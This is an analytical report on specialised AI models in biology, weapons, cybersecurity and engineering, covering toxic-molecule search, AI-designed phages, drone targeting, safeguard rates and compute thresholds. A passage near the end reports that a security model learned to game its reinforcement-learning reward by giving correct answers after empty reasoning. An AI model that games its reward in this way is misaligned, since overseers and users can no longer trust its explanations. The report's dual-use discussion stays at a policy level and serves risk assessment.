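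### A drug-discovery model and toxic molecules

In 2022, researchers at a company used a model that normally proposed medicines to search for toxic molecules instead. It generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design. The candidates included known chemical warfare agents and new structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers published the result as a warning and withheld operational detail.

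Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The toxicity figures were predictions, and some of the new structures may be harmless, unstable or impossible to make. The known agents on the list suggest that the search was heading toward dangerous molecules. According to the review, the experiment established how easily someone could redirect the model, but not that the new molecules were toxic.

That narrower finding still matters for the law. The company's purpose was medical, so a rule based on a model's intended use would have missed the danger. A compute threshold would also have missed it, because the search needed so little computation. Gupta and Reddie's definition of a weaponised system fits better, because it includes harmful capabilities that a trivial modification would make available. But a regulator applying it would need to know whether the predictions were accurate, which only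 laboratory work could establish.

### A genome model that designed working viruses

Laboratory work makes the next case stronger. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, released in 2025 and later published in the journal *Science*, King, Driscoll and colleagues report the first working virus genomes designed in full by such models. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria, and doctors hope to use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

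The researchers used models from the Evo family, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They fine-tuned the models on the genomes of related phages and had them generate thousands of new genomes based on one small natural phage. After screening these by computer, they tested 285 in the laboratory, and 16 (5.6%) produced working phages. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025), the developers' own account, reports that each of the 16 differed from its nearest natural relative by between 67 and 392 mutations. Thirteen contained mutations that appear in no known natural sequence. One combined parts of two distantly related phages, which human designers had tried and failed to do.

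Stanford's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) reports that a few of the AI-designed phages had higher fitness than the natural phage. A mixture of them overcame three strains of bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage.

This is the best public evidence that a specialised model can produce something new that works in the physical world. However, the success rate applies only to designs that had already passed the researchers' screening, so the rate for all the models' designs was probably much lower. The models varied a virus that already worked, and the most unusual design still shared 93% of its sequence with a natural phage. All 16 infected only two of the eight bacterial strains tested, as the researchers intended, and none posed a risk to people. Success with an 11-gene phage gives little indication of whether a model could design a virus that spreads between humans.

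The work also took a great deal of human skill. The team had to write new software to interpret the generated genomes, decide what a good one should look like, and develop a way to test hundreds of them. *From prompts to genomes*, a 2026 paper on AI-driven sequence design, distinguishes a genome's fluency from its feasibility. A model can write a genome that looks natural but can't replicate, because replication requires its parts to work together inside a living cell.

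### The compute behind the phages

Arc Institute's account does not state how much compute the project used, but it gives enough to estimate what fine-tuning added. The researchers trained on 14,466 genomes. If these averaged about 5,400 letters of DNA, the length of the phage they started from, the total was roughly 78 million letters. The first Evo model read DNA one letter at a time and had 7 billion parameters, according to *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics*. For a model of that size, one pass through the data would take:

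6 × (7 × 10^9) × (7.8 × 10^7) ≈ 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP

The number of passes makes little difference to the legal position, because even a hundred would take about 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's fixed fallback threshold for most modified models.

Training the base models took far more computation. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that some genome models were trained with more than 10^23 operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US order. If that order were still in force, it might cover one or more of the models used to design the phages. The EU's indicative test would probably exclude them, as it excludes ESM3.

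A compute threshold set for this field could have flagged a large base model, but not the fine-tuning that adapted it to one kind of virus. To detect the fine-tuning, a regulator would have to look at its data or purpose.

### Ratings of risk

One experiment can't show how common worrying models are. The research organisation RAND, working with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to find out by surveying biological tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) identified 1,131 tools and scored 57 of the most advanced on their misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability.

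RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that the team rated 13 of the 57 tools red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Zakaria adds that more than 60% of the red tools were open source, and that the 57 tools came from developers in 24 countries.

The team picked the 57 tools because they were advanced, so the 23% figure does not apply to biological AI tools in general. A typical tool would presumably score lower. The ratings are also judgements about what a tool might contribute to misuse, and RAND did not measure whether anyone could do more harm with it. Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose which tools to examine in greater depth, which seems the right use for it.

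RAND describes existing assessments, including its own, as mostly static. It is building a successor to track new tools as they appear, and plans to have software search the web for them and read their technical descriptions. This should work for a field that publishes as much as academic biology does, but it would find few private models, and even fewer in industrial engineering.

### How many models have safeguards

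Epoch AI checked 1,196 models for documented safeguards, such as filtering dangerous sequences out of the training data, blocking harmful outputs or restricting who can use the model.

| Group | Share with any documented safeguard |
|---|---|
| All models | 3.2% |
| The 72 notable models | 35% |
| Frontier language models | 95% |
| All other biological models | 1.4% |

The last figure works out at fewer than 20 specialised models. In an earlier count, Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards in under 3% of about 360 models (*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, 2025). The two samples differ too much to establish a trend, but safeguards were rare in both.

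The true share could be somewhat higher. Software extracted most of the information, and staff checked each safeguard it reported, so they would have caught false reports more easily than omissions. Some developers may also have taken precautions without describing them.

A more serious difficulty is that many of these models don't need safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) gives lower priority to tools that only classify data or check its quality than to tools that contribute to biological design and engineering. The distinction is sensible, although the Forum represents large AI developers, who might prefer regulators to look elsewhere. Neither count gives the share of high-concern models that have safeguards, which would be a better measure.

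The safeguards that do exist may not hold. Arc Institute says that Evo "cannot generate human viral sequences" because its developers excluded such data from training. Epoch AI warns that users can remove some safeguards from models with public weights, so "cannot" is too strong. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, 2026) found that general coding agents can help people with no background in biology adapt biological models, though it judges the present risk to be low. If coding agents get better at this, the shortage of people who can modify specialised models will offer less protection.

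### Where specialised tools win and where they fail

In biology, specialised models sometimes outperform larger, more general ones. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review of the field for the security non-profit NTI, cites a November 2025 benchmarking study in which purpose-built models beat large DNA models at predicting how active a gene would be and at identifying the mutations that change its activity. Fine-tuning the large models might close the gap.

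That study doesn't show that small tools beat frontier chatbots, because the losing models were also biological models, general only in the sense that they had learned from many kinds of DNA. A better comparison is GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model built for the life sciences and released to approved users in April 2026. It outperformed the general GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks in a biology benchmark, a useful but not decisive improvement, much like the results for specialised legal and coding models. GPT-Rosalind also comes from a frontier developer, so its results are weak evidence of what a smaller company could build.

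Teran reports that biological models still do badly on cases that differ greatly from their training data, and at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, likewise describes current models as limited in predicting how a pathogen causes disease. Pannu and colleagues list one AI capability that would cause concern for each kind of dangerous research that biologists already recognise, and say that only one of these examples had been fully realised and scientifically validated.

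Poor generalisation makes some of the worst scenarios less likely for now, because a truly novel weapon would be unlike anything in the training data. It offers less protection against modest changes to something that already exists. The phage designs were changes of this kind, and 16 of them worked. Private data may also help where public models generalise poorly, because a case that is unfamiliar to a public model may be familiar to one trained on a company's records.

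### Uplift and the steps after design

A model can design something dangerous without giving an attacker any uplift, meaning a better chance of success than existing means provide. Researchers measure uplift as the difference or ratio between the chances of success with and without the model, so the result depends on what the attacker is assumed to have without it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The study concluded that chatbots would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. Later studies with 45 and 100 participants included such a group and found no statistically significant uplift.

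Those studies assessed plans and information, which come early in a long sequence. Someone with harmful intentions would also have to turn a design into a physical agent, test it and release it effectively. A simple model shows why the position of the weak step matters. Suppose a plan has four steps, and that the chances of completing each one after the last are 50%, 20%, 10% and 50%. The chance of completing them all is:

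0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%

If a tool makes the first step certain, the overall probability doubles to 1%. But if the attacker could already complete that step, perhaps by copying a known agent, the tool adds nothing. The numbers are invented, and real steps are unlikely to be this independent, but the example shows why sceptics want evidence about the whole sequence.

Brian Hie, who led the phage research, uses a version of this argument to defend releasing Evo 2 openly. According to Stanford, he acknowledges that someone could misuse a modified version, but considers existing pathogens a greater risk because they are easier to obtain and produce than AI designs. Hie has a professional interest in open release. His argument also addresses only likelihood, and an attacker who succeeded with an improved agent might kill far more people. Righetti and colleagues describe a traditional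 division of risks in which chatbots "raise the floor" by helping novices, while specialised models "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design something worse. A measure based only on the chance of success would miss the second effect.

### The sceptical case

Peppin and colleagues reviewed research published up to late 2024 and concluded that neither chatbots nor biological tools posed an immediate risk. They found no known case of anyone using a biological AI tool to cause real harm. AlphaFold's predicted structures were less useful for drug discovery than structures measured in the laboratory, partly because AlphaFold can't account for conditions such as acidity and temperature. Peppin and colleagues reasoned that tools this unreliable for scientists trying to make medicines would also be of limited use to people trying to cause harm.

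They also stressed tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from instructions. Even state weapons programmes with trained staff found it hard to give a pathogen the properties they wanted. Designing an entirely new one would take a well-resourced team with several kinds of expertise. They therefore thought the risk from biological tools comes mainly from states and sophisticated users, a much smaller group than everyone with access to a chatbot.

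The review came out before the phage study, which weakens its claim that biological tools are too brittle to design much that works. Coding agents have also improved greatly since then. But the phage study still required skilled people and a laboratory, which if anything supports the review's point about expertise. Several of the review's authors worked at Cohere or Mistral, companies that develop general models and would benefit from lighter rules on them.

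Peppin and colleagues are also less opposed to direct oversight than their review's conclusion suggests. They advise researchers to focus on models built or fine-tuned for biology rather than on all general-purpose models. Like Heim and Koessler, they doubt that compute thresholds suit these tools. They largely agree with Gupta and Reddie about which models to examine, but not about how urgent the danger is.

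Others expect the greatest danger to come from combining technologies. Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the risk to the combination of frontier models, biological data and manufacturing technology. Zakaria similarly warns that barriers to misuse could fall when developers connect biological tools to general AI that can plan and repeat experiments. Automation could also eventually weaken the sceptics' point about laboratory skill. Teran describes a project in which GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments through an automated laboratory, but reports that such laboratories can automate only particular workflows and lack a human researcher's flexibility.

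### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct test of laboratory skill is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the production of a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

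Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. People with chatbots did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), and they tended to get further through the other tasks before failing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with chatbots came to think less of the chatbots, while people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

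The trial can't rule out a meaningful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them, but the actual rates were so low that the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis of all the tasks combined, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbots could have helped substantially or not at all, but the effect probably wasn't enormous. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

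A more basic limitation of the trial, for the dispute over narrow models, is that it tested chatbots rather than specialised tools. It also tested novices, while the main worry about specialised models is that they might help people who are already skilled. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors on some of the work that chatbots did badly, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case.

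The chatbots have also changed. According to Teran, Anthropic and OpenAI both judged that their leading models of April 2026 could give meaningful uplift to users with some technical background, but not expert-level help with novel catastrophic weapons. No trial on the scale of Hong's supports these self-assessments.

A comparable trial of specialised tools would recruit trained biologists and give all of them the same general AI, laboratory and harmless design problem. Half would also get the specialised model. Researchers would compare how many of each group's designs worked and how well the successful ones performed. The phage study had no such comparison, so it shows that experts with a specialised model can succeed, but not how much the model contributed.

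### What private data would add

Biological data can cost far more than the computation that uses it. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices. The public archive of protein structures it learned from cost around $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. Hardly anyone with only enough money to train the model could have recreated the archive.

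The scarcest data is functional data, which records what molecules do. Scientists have collected huge numbers of DNA and protein sequences, which are relatively cheap to read, but testing whether a protein binds to a target or a compound damages the liver takes an experiment each time. Pannu and colleagues identify the shortage of functional data as a barrier to better models. Drug companies have accumulated a lot of it, including results for failed compounds that are unknown outside the company.

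Companies now treat these records as a competitive advantage. Teran reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, attributed substantial gains in its latest system to private data and methods, and that Boltz, which makes an open protein model, has agreed to train models on Pfizer's unpublished data. Of the evidence here, Isomorphic's results come closest to showing that private records improve a model. But the company changed its data and methods together and published neither, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

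Drug companies that pool unpublished protein structures could test whether private data adds specific knowledge or a broader ability. They could train one model on public structures and an otherwise identical one on both public and pooled structures, using the same compute, and test both on proteins that neither had seen. If the second model did better only on proteins similar to those in the pool, private data would be adding specific knowledge, as it seems to have done for Nvidia's chip designers. Improvement on proteins unlike those in the pool would be more worrying for regulators, because the model would have gained a broader ability that the companies' own records might not reveal. The effect of filtering ESM3's training data was largely confined to viral proteins, which suggests that private data would add specific knowledge.

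Most company data concerns the targets of medicines, and training on it might improve a model's drug design without making the model more useful to an attacker. Toxicity records are an exception, because the same predictions that help a chemist avoid toxic compounds could help someone else find them. The 2022 experiment relied on predictions that nobody had checked. A company with thousands of toxicity measurements could make such predictions more reliable, which is a reason to judge a dataset's sensitivity separately from the model's size or purpose.

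Private ownership also limits who can misuse a model. Isomorphic Labs does not give outsiders access to its latest models, so an attacker would have to steal one or get help from an insider. Teran points out that this also leaves governments and researchers less able to see what the best models can do. The same trade-off would apply to a private engineering model, but the biological results can't establish how capable that model would be. A protein model learns from sequences that evolution has tested over billions of years, and an engineering company has no comparable data.

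## Evidence from weapons, cyber and industrial engineering

An army at war gathers a lot of data on what works. Ukraine has years of drone and camera footage of the fighting, which its engineers use to train small models that recognise targets. Gupta and Reddie cite this and Zhousidun, a set of labelled images of American and allied warships, as their two military examples of dangerous systems far below the compute thresholds. Both examples are real, but Gupta and Reddie describe them less cautiously than the original sources do.

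### Small models on Ukrainian drones

Gupta and Reddie say that Ukraine's military is deploying models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on modest Nvidia Jetson Orin computers. They cite *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the think tank CSIS by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. The report draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers.

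The report supports their main point. Ukrainian developers take open-source vision models, retrain them on small, task-specific datasets, and run them on cheap chips. One company's guidance module costs $50 to $100. The defence ministry's team found that several small models analysed drone footage more accurately than a single comprehensive model.

The details are less certain. The case studies mention the Jetson Orin in only one reconnaissance drone and give no parameter counts, although models of this kind normally have millions of parameters. Gupta and Reddie also describe the deployment as "at scale", which was generous at the time. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that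 the military wanted to raise the share to half in 2025.

A pilot flies one of these drones close enough to see a target and selects it. Software then steers the last 100 to 1,000 metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. CSIS reports that this raises the success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%. The average number of drones needed per hit is one divided by the success rate, or about 8 drones at 12% and 1.3 at 75%. This fits the report's statement that one or two drones can now do what previously took eight or nine.

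The gain depends on the pilot's skill. Highly skilled pilots hit their targets 30–50% of the time without the software, so the software might only double their success rate. The figures come from interviews with people who use or sell these systems rather than from controlled trials, and a hit means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

It is also unclear how much secret data contributes. The defence ministry lets approved companies train on selected parts of its dataset inside a protected system. But the company ZIR trained its software on open-source data, and CSIS reports that the software can lock on to vehicles and infantry from a kilometre away. The report does not compare the two approaches.

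Gupta and Reddie argue more broadly that a small model helping cheap drones destroy expensive tanks can affect a war more than a far larger general model with harmless uses. The Ukrainian evidence fits this argument well, and the drones clearly meet Gupta and Reddie's definition of weaponised AI. But the effect builds up over thousands of strikes, each on a target that a person chose, whereas California's SB 53 addresses single catastrophic incidents.

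### The Zhousidun ship images

Gupta and Reddie state that the Zhousidun dataset was created to train a model "designed to identify and target" radar and missile components on destroyers. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024), the original study, which both of them worked on, was much less certain about the dataset's purpose. An account apparently linked to ShanghaiTech University had posted the 608 images on a public website. The study says the creator could have been a navy scientist, a university researcher or an undergraduate hoping to impress employers.

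The images in Zhousidun came from news outlets, military websites and Google Earth. It is an example of a narrow dataset, but it can't show what private data adds because its sources are public.

Gupta and colleagues trained a standard object detector on 557 of the images and tested it on the other 51. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed objects and false detections. A detection counted only if the model's box overlapped the true one by at least half. The detector scored 0.93, which many people would consider good enough for targeting.

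They then built a computer-generated scene of a destroyer at sea and tested the same detector on views of the ship from many angles. Its score fell to 0.45, and to 0.34 for views like those from a satellite. Across all angles, 87% of its detections were correct, but it found only 26% of the components. Gupta and colleagues thought it unlikely that any military would use such a model.

They also expected that a small set of real images and better training methods could turn it into a powerful detector. They did not test this. If they are right, the real images are the scarce input, since a navy can collect close-up pictures of foreign destroyers much more easily than a student can.

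Compute would not be an obstacle for either of them. The researchers used ten Nvidia P100 chips from 2016. If training had taken a full day at roughly peak speed, 10^13 operations a second per chip, it would have used about 9 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than one ten-thousandth of the EU's indicative figure for a general-purpose model.

### Cisco's cybersecurity model

Small cybersecurity models have a fuller public record. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, describe one that Cisco, the networking company, built from an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Cisco first continued its pretraining on 8 billion tokens of proprietary security data. By the usual formula, this took:

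6 × (8 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP

The researchers then fine-tuned it on about two million examples they had generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Some of the model's reasoning skill therefore came from a frontier developer's model.

The table compares it with Meta's own chat model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-5. Scores are out of 100.

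| Test | Meta's 8B chat model | Cisco's 8B model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting known software flaws by type | 53.1 | 75.3 | 72.8 |
| The same task with recent flaws | 47.3 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| Rating how severe a flaw is | 81.1 | 85.6 | 90.3 |
| Identifying attackers' techniques | 13.2 | 49.1 | 57.8 |
| Questions about cyber threats | 60.7 | 69.1 | 81.9 |
| Questions that need several steps | 33.5 | 41.1 | 64.3 |
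| Average of four tests of broad security knowledge | 80 | 80 | 92 |

Cisco's model beat GPT-5 at sorting known flaws, though by only 0.3 points on recent ones, and trailed GPT-5 on the other eight tests. Specialisation greatly improved some skills, but the model was no better than Meta's on broad security knowledge.

None of these tests requires a model to break into a computer. They measure knowledge and classification, which help both defenders and attackers, so they can't establish whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI's experiment with its own open model came closer to testing that, and there too the specialised version did not outperform a stronger general model in cybersecurity.

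Frontier models have also improved. In April 2025, the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) reported that Cisco's first version matched GPT-4o-mini on certain security tasks. Less than a year later, the natural comparison was GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Unless Cisco has made similar progress, the gap at the end of 2026 is probably wider than the one in the table.

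Cisco published the model's weights without giving it dedicated safety training. Yang and colleagues report good safety results when the model runs with suitable instructions and filters, but anyone who downloads it can leave those out. For now, it might appeal to attackers mainly because they can run it privately and it will answer their questions.

### Who trains on sensitive engineering records

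Industrial engineering has produced much less public evidence. ChipNeMo is one example from chip design, but peer-reviewed tests of models trained on private aerospace or nuclear records are hard to find. Companies more often announce that they use AI without saying how well it works. *Bringing customers to the frontier*, a customer list from the French AI developer Mistral, includes Airbus and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. Its entries are one-line advertisements with no accuracy figures.

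The same list includes a defence laboratory, Singapore's DSO National Laboratories, which worked with Mistral to build a custom language model using Forge, a commercial training service. The entry gives no information about the training data or what the model can do.

Ukraine discloses more about its military AI than most countries do. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the country's Avengers AI Labs platform holds more than 5 million annotated battlefield frames. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The 70% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many false alarms the systems raise or how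 many targets soldiers would have found anyway.

Many companies now train models on this kind of data. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes a secure "Dataroom" where Ukrainian defence firms can train and test their models. By June, more than 100 firms had used it, according to UNN's *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ* (2026). *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported that month that the firm Enabled Intelligence would train drone models on footage from the war.

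Britain gained access to the Avengers platform in August 2026, and Ukraine announced a similar data-sharing partnership with Germany in April. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* names three British start-ups in the pilot projects. The first project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that guards a military site. An unnamed defence source confirmed the more sensitive possibility that Britain might use the data to identify targets (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

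Even the terms of military AI work can be hard to learn in the United States. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The documents cover Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and provide for a two-way exchange of information between each company and the Pentagon. Because these companies are frontier developers, the documents reveal little about specialised models at ordinary defence contractors.

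### What the silence is worth

No public case shows a private engineering model that could cause a catastrophe. How reassuring this is depends on whether such a model would have become public.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that one exists, and a 95% chance that its owner would have kept it secret. After hearing of no such model, this person should lower the estimate only slightly:

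(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 9.5%

If owners kept only half of such models secret, the same absence of public cases would lower the estimate to about 5%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a lack of public cases is weaker evidence in weapons engineering than in academic biology, where researchers publish most of what they build.

Secrecy is not evidence of danger either. A company with a mediocre model has the same commercial reasons to hide its data as a company with an exceptional one, and perhaps more reason to hide its test results. Public information probably overrepresents successes, because ministries want support from allies and developers want customers.

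### What a model adds to its documents

A thief or a spy could cause harm with the records themselves, so the model matters only for the risk it adds. It might let someone recover records they couldn't otherwise get, or it might have learned something that no single record contains.

Language models can memorise passages from their training data, especially passages repeated during training, as ChipNeMo's expert examples were. Someone with a copy of such a model could try to extract private text by questioning it. But a model can also produce false but convincing measurements or part numbers, which an outsider would struggle to distinguish from real ones.

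How much of its training data a model could retain depends partly on its size. ChipNeMo's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and its 24 billion training tokens would take up roughly 100 gigabytes as plain text. It therefore has enough space to memorise a large share of that text, although it also needs the space for general language. A drone's target detector with 50 million parameters would take up only about 100 megabytes. If its developers trained it on 5 million frames, that would leave 20 bytes per frame, far too little to store a picture. Stealing ChipNeMo might therefore expose the company's documents, whereas a thief who took the detector would mostly gain the ability to recognise targets.

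Practical know-how is harder to trace. The operators of a chemical plant may have learned to slow a process down when several readings drift together, without anyone writing this down. A model trained on thousands of process logs might learn the same pattern. An outsider using the model would then get know-how that no stolen document could provide, at least for a plant with similar equipment.

This example is hypothetical, but drone guidance is a real case of software replacing practical skill. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying used to take extensive practice. The software does the difficult part for them rather than teaching them to do it, which is possible because the whole task runs through a camera and motors that a computer can control. Much laboratory and workshop skill, by contrast, is manual,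 and logs record only what the sensors measure.

### Four routes to harm

Theft of a model's weights matters most when the model is deployed in places its training data never goes. Ukraine keeps its battlefield data on government computers, and British companies can't download it. But drones carry the finished models toward the enemy, who may recover one that crashes, so developers encrypt the software. CSIS says that an adversary can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption greatly slows copying of its AI.

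A thief who breaks into a company's network may be able to take the documents as well as the model, and the documents would be more accurate than the model's account of them. The model would then mainly help a thief who has no experts to interpret the documents. Some stolen models would also lose value quickly. Ukrainian developers keep retraining their detectors because the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. But a model of a stable chemical process could remain useful for years.

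An insider often has some of the records already, but a model can give them access to the rest. If a company trains one model on every department's files, an employee might learn about a project they have no permission to see. A retrieval system can check permissions for each document before passing it to the model, but the company can't apply the same check to information that training has mixed into the weights. The company can, however, log every question put to the model. The risk of exposing restricted information follows from how training works, but no reported case from these fields shows how often it happens.

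The best evidence is for deliberate use by states. A defence ministry already owns the documents and employs people who understand them, so it gains labour and speed from a model but little information. Analysts could not easily watch 100,000 video feeds a month, for example. Ukraine's Zvook system, which listens for approaching drones and missiles, needs about a week of recordings to learn the sound of a new weapon, and its developers can then update every listening station remotely. These systems are used for detection and guidance. The public record does not show whether a specialised model has helped a state design a fundamentally new weapon.

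Engineering errors can cause harm without hostile intent. A model may lose the author, date and revision number that accompany a technical report, because its answer can blend several reports of different ages. Conditions can also change after training. The defence ministry's first models were trained on data from cameras beside Ukrainian roads, and became less useful when Russian forces withdrew from the north and the fighting moved to a more conventional front.

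Such failures are easy to overlook. The Zhousidun detector missed about three quarters of the components in the synthetic scenes, but it was usually right when it reported one, so a user who checked only its reports would have trusted it. Yang and colleagues found a different problem during reinforcement learning. Their model learned to give correct answers after empty or nonsensical reasoning, because the reward depended only on the answer. They added a penalty for missing, very short or repetitive reasoning, but this could not ensure that the reasoning had led to the answer.

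An engineer who approves a design after reading a model's explanation could be misled in the same way. Even a model that isn't exceptionally capable could cause this kind of accident if people trusted it more than its tests justified.

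## Whether lower thresholds or capability tests would find these models

The simplest way to bring specialised models under AI law would be to lower the compute threshold. One such model is ChipNeMo, Nvidia's chip-design assistant. Nvidia added about 10^22 FLOP to a base model that had already taken 8.4 × 10^23. The total, roughly 8.5 × 10^23, is less than a tenth of the EU's 10^25, the lowest threshold that now triggers heavy duties.

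### A threshold of 10^22 FLOP

At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler give, 10^22 FLOP would have cost about $7,000. That much compute is enough to train a billion-parameter model on 1.7 trillion tokens, and such a model can run on a laptop. A threshold at this level would cover nearly every recent language model, and a developer could easily spend more on lawyers and testing than on training.

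Whether a lower compute threshold covered ChipNeMo would depend on which compute the law counted. If the law counted total compute, it would cover ChipNeMo, but it would also cover a hospital that fine-tuned a downloaded model on a thousand of its own letters, because the base model would already be over the threshold. If the law counted only the compute added by further training, the hospital would be exempt and Nvidia would be barely over the threshold. Nvidia could have stayed under it by leaving out about 300 million of its 24.1 billion training tokens.

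In the EU, the European Commission would have to lower both the threshold and the one-third fraction in its rule for companies that modify someone else's model. A limit of 1% would cover ChipNeMo, at 1.2%. But if a company added the same 10^22 FLOP to Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which probably took at least 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the addition would be less than 0.3%, and the company would be exempt even though it started with a stronger base model.

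### Puri's study of small models

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) gives the most detailed argument that compute rules overlook small models. Puri, a researcher at RAND, downloaded test results for more than 5,000 open language models from a public leaderboard. He averaged each model's scores on six tests of skills such as reasoning and mathematics, then tracked how the model size needed to reach a given average changed over time. For an average of 35%, the required size fell about tenfold in a year. The tenfold figure comes from that score alone, although the paper's abstract presents it as a general result. The required size also fell for the other four averages he examined, which went up to 50%. The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%.

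A smaller model does not necessarily take less compute to train. Training compute is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so a developer who cuts the parameters tenfold and uses ten times as many tokens needs the same compute. Puri's result therefore shows mainly that people can run a capable model on cheaper machines. He also warns that developers may have tuned some models to do well on these tests.

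He then estimated how much computing power an attacker would need for disinformation, targeted phishing emails, voice-cloning fraud and fake images. He based the scale of each campaign on a historical case, such as the 50,000 to 100,000 posts of a disinformation campaign around the Brexit vote. He split the campaigns into individual pieces of text, image and audio, and measured the computing power needed to generate each piece on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. Ten of these chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than his highest estimate for any of the campaigns.

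Puri made the same measurements for ordinary work, including protein structure prediction, call-centre transcription and training a recommendation system. Each job needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. With the compute for a single biomedical experiment, an attacker could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of content. A compute limit low enough to prevent the harmful campaigns would therefore also prevent this ordinary work.

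Most of this is compute for running models, so it is more relevant to chip export controls than to training thresholds. Puri also studied general models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this size could carry out the campaigns. The harms he considers are digital, and he did not examine models that companies trained on engineering records.

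Any compute threshold low enough to cover a detector that researchers trained on pictures of warships would also cover Thomson Reuters's legal and tax model. Training the detector took at most about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, while training the legal model took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP by the company's estimate, about 50,000 times as much.

### How many models each threshold would cover

A regulator also has to cope with the number of models above the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this number in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that developers would use 30–40% of it to train models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes following the 2017–2023 pattern.

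| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run | Not given | 14–16 a year, 2025–2028 | 6–35 |

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows faster each year, while the number above a threshold tied to the largest training run stays fairly steady. The moving threshold would suit a regulator that has a fixed staff and cares only about the frontier. It would be useless for finding ChipNeMo, because the gap between a 10^22 FLOP adaptation and the threshold would widen every year.

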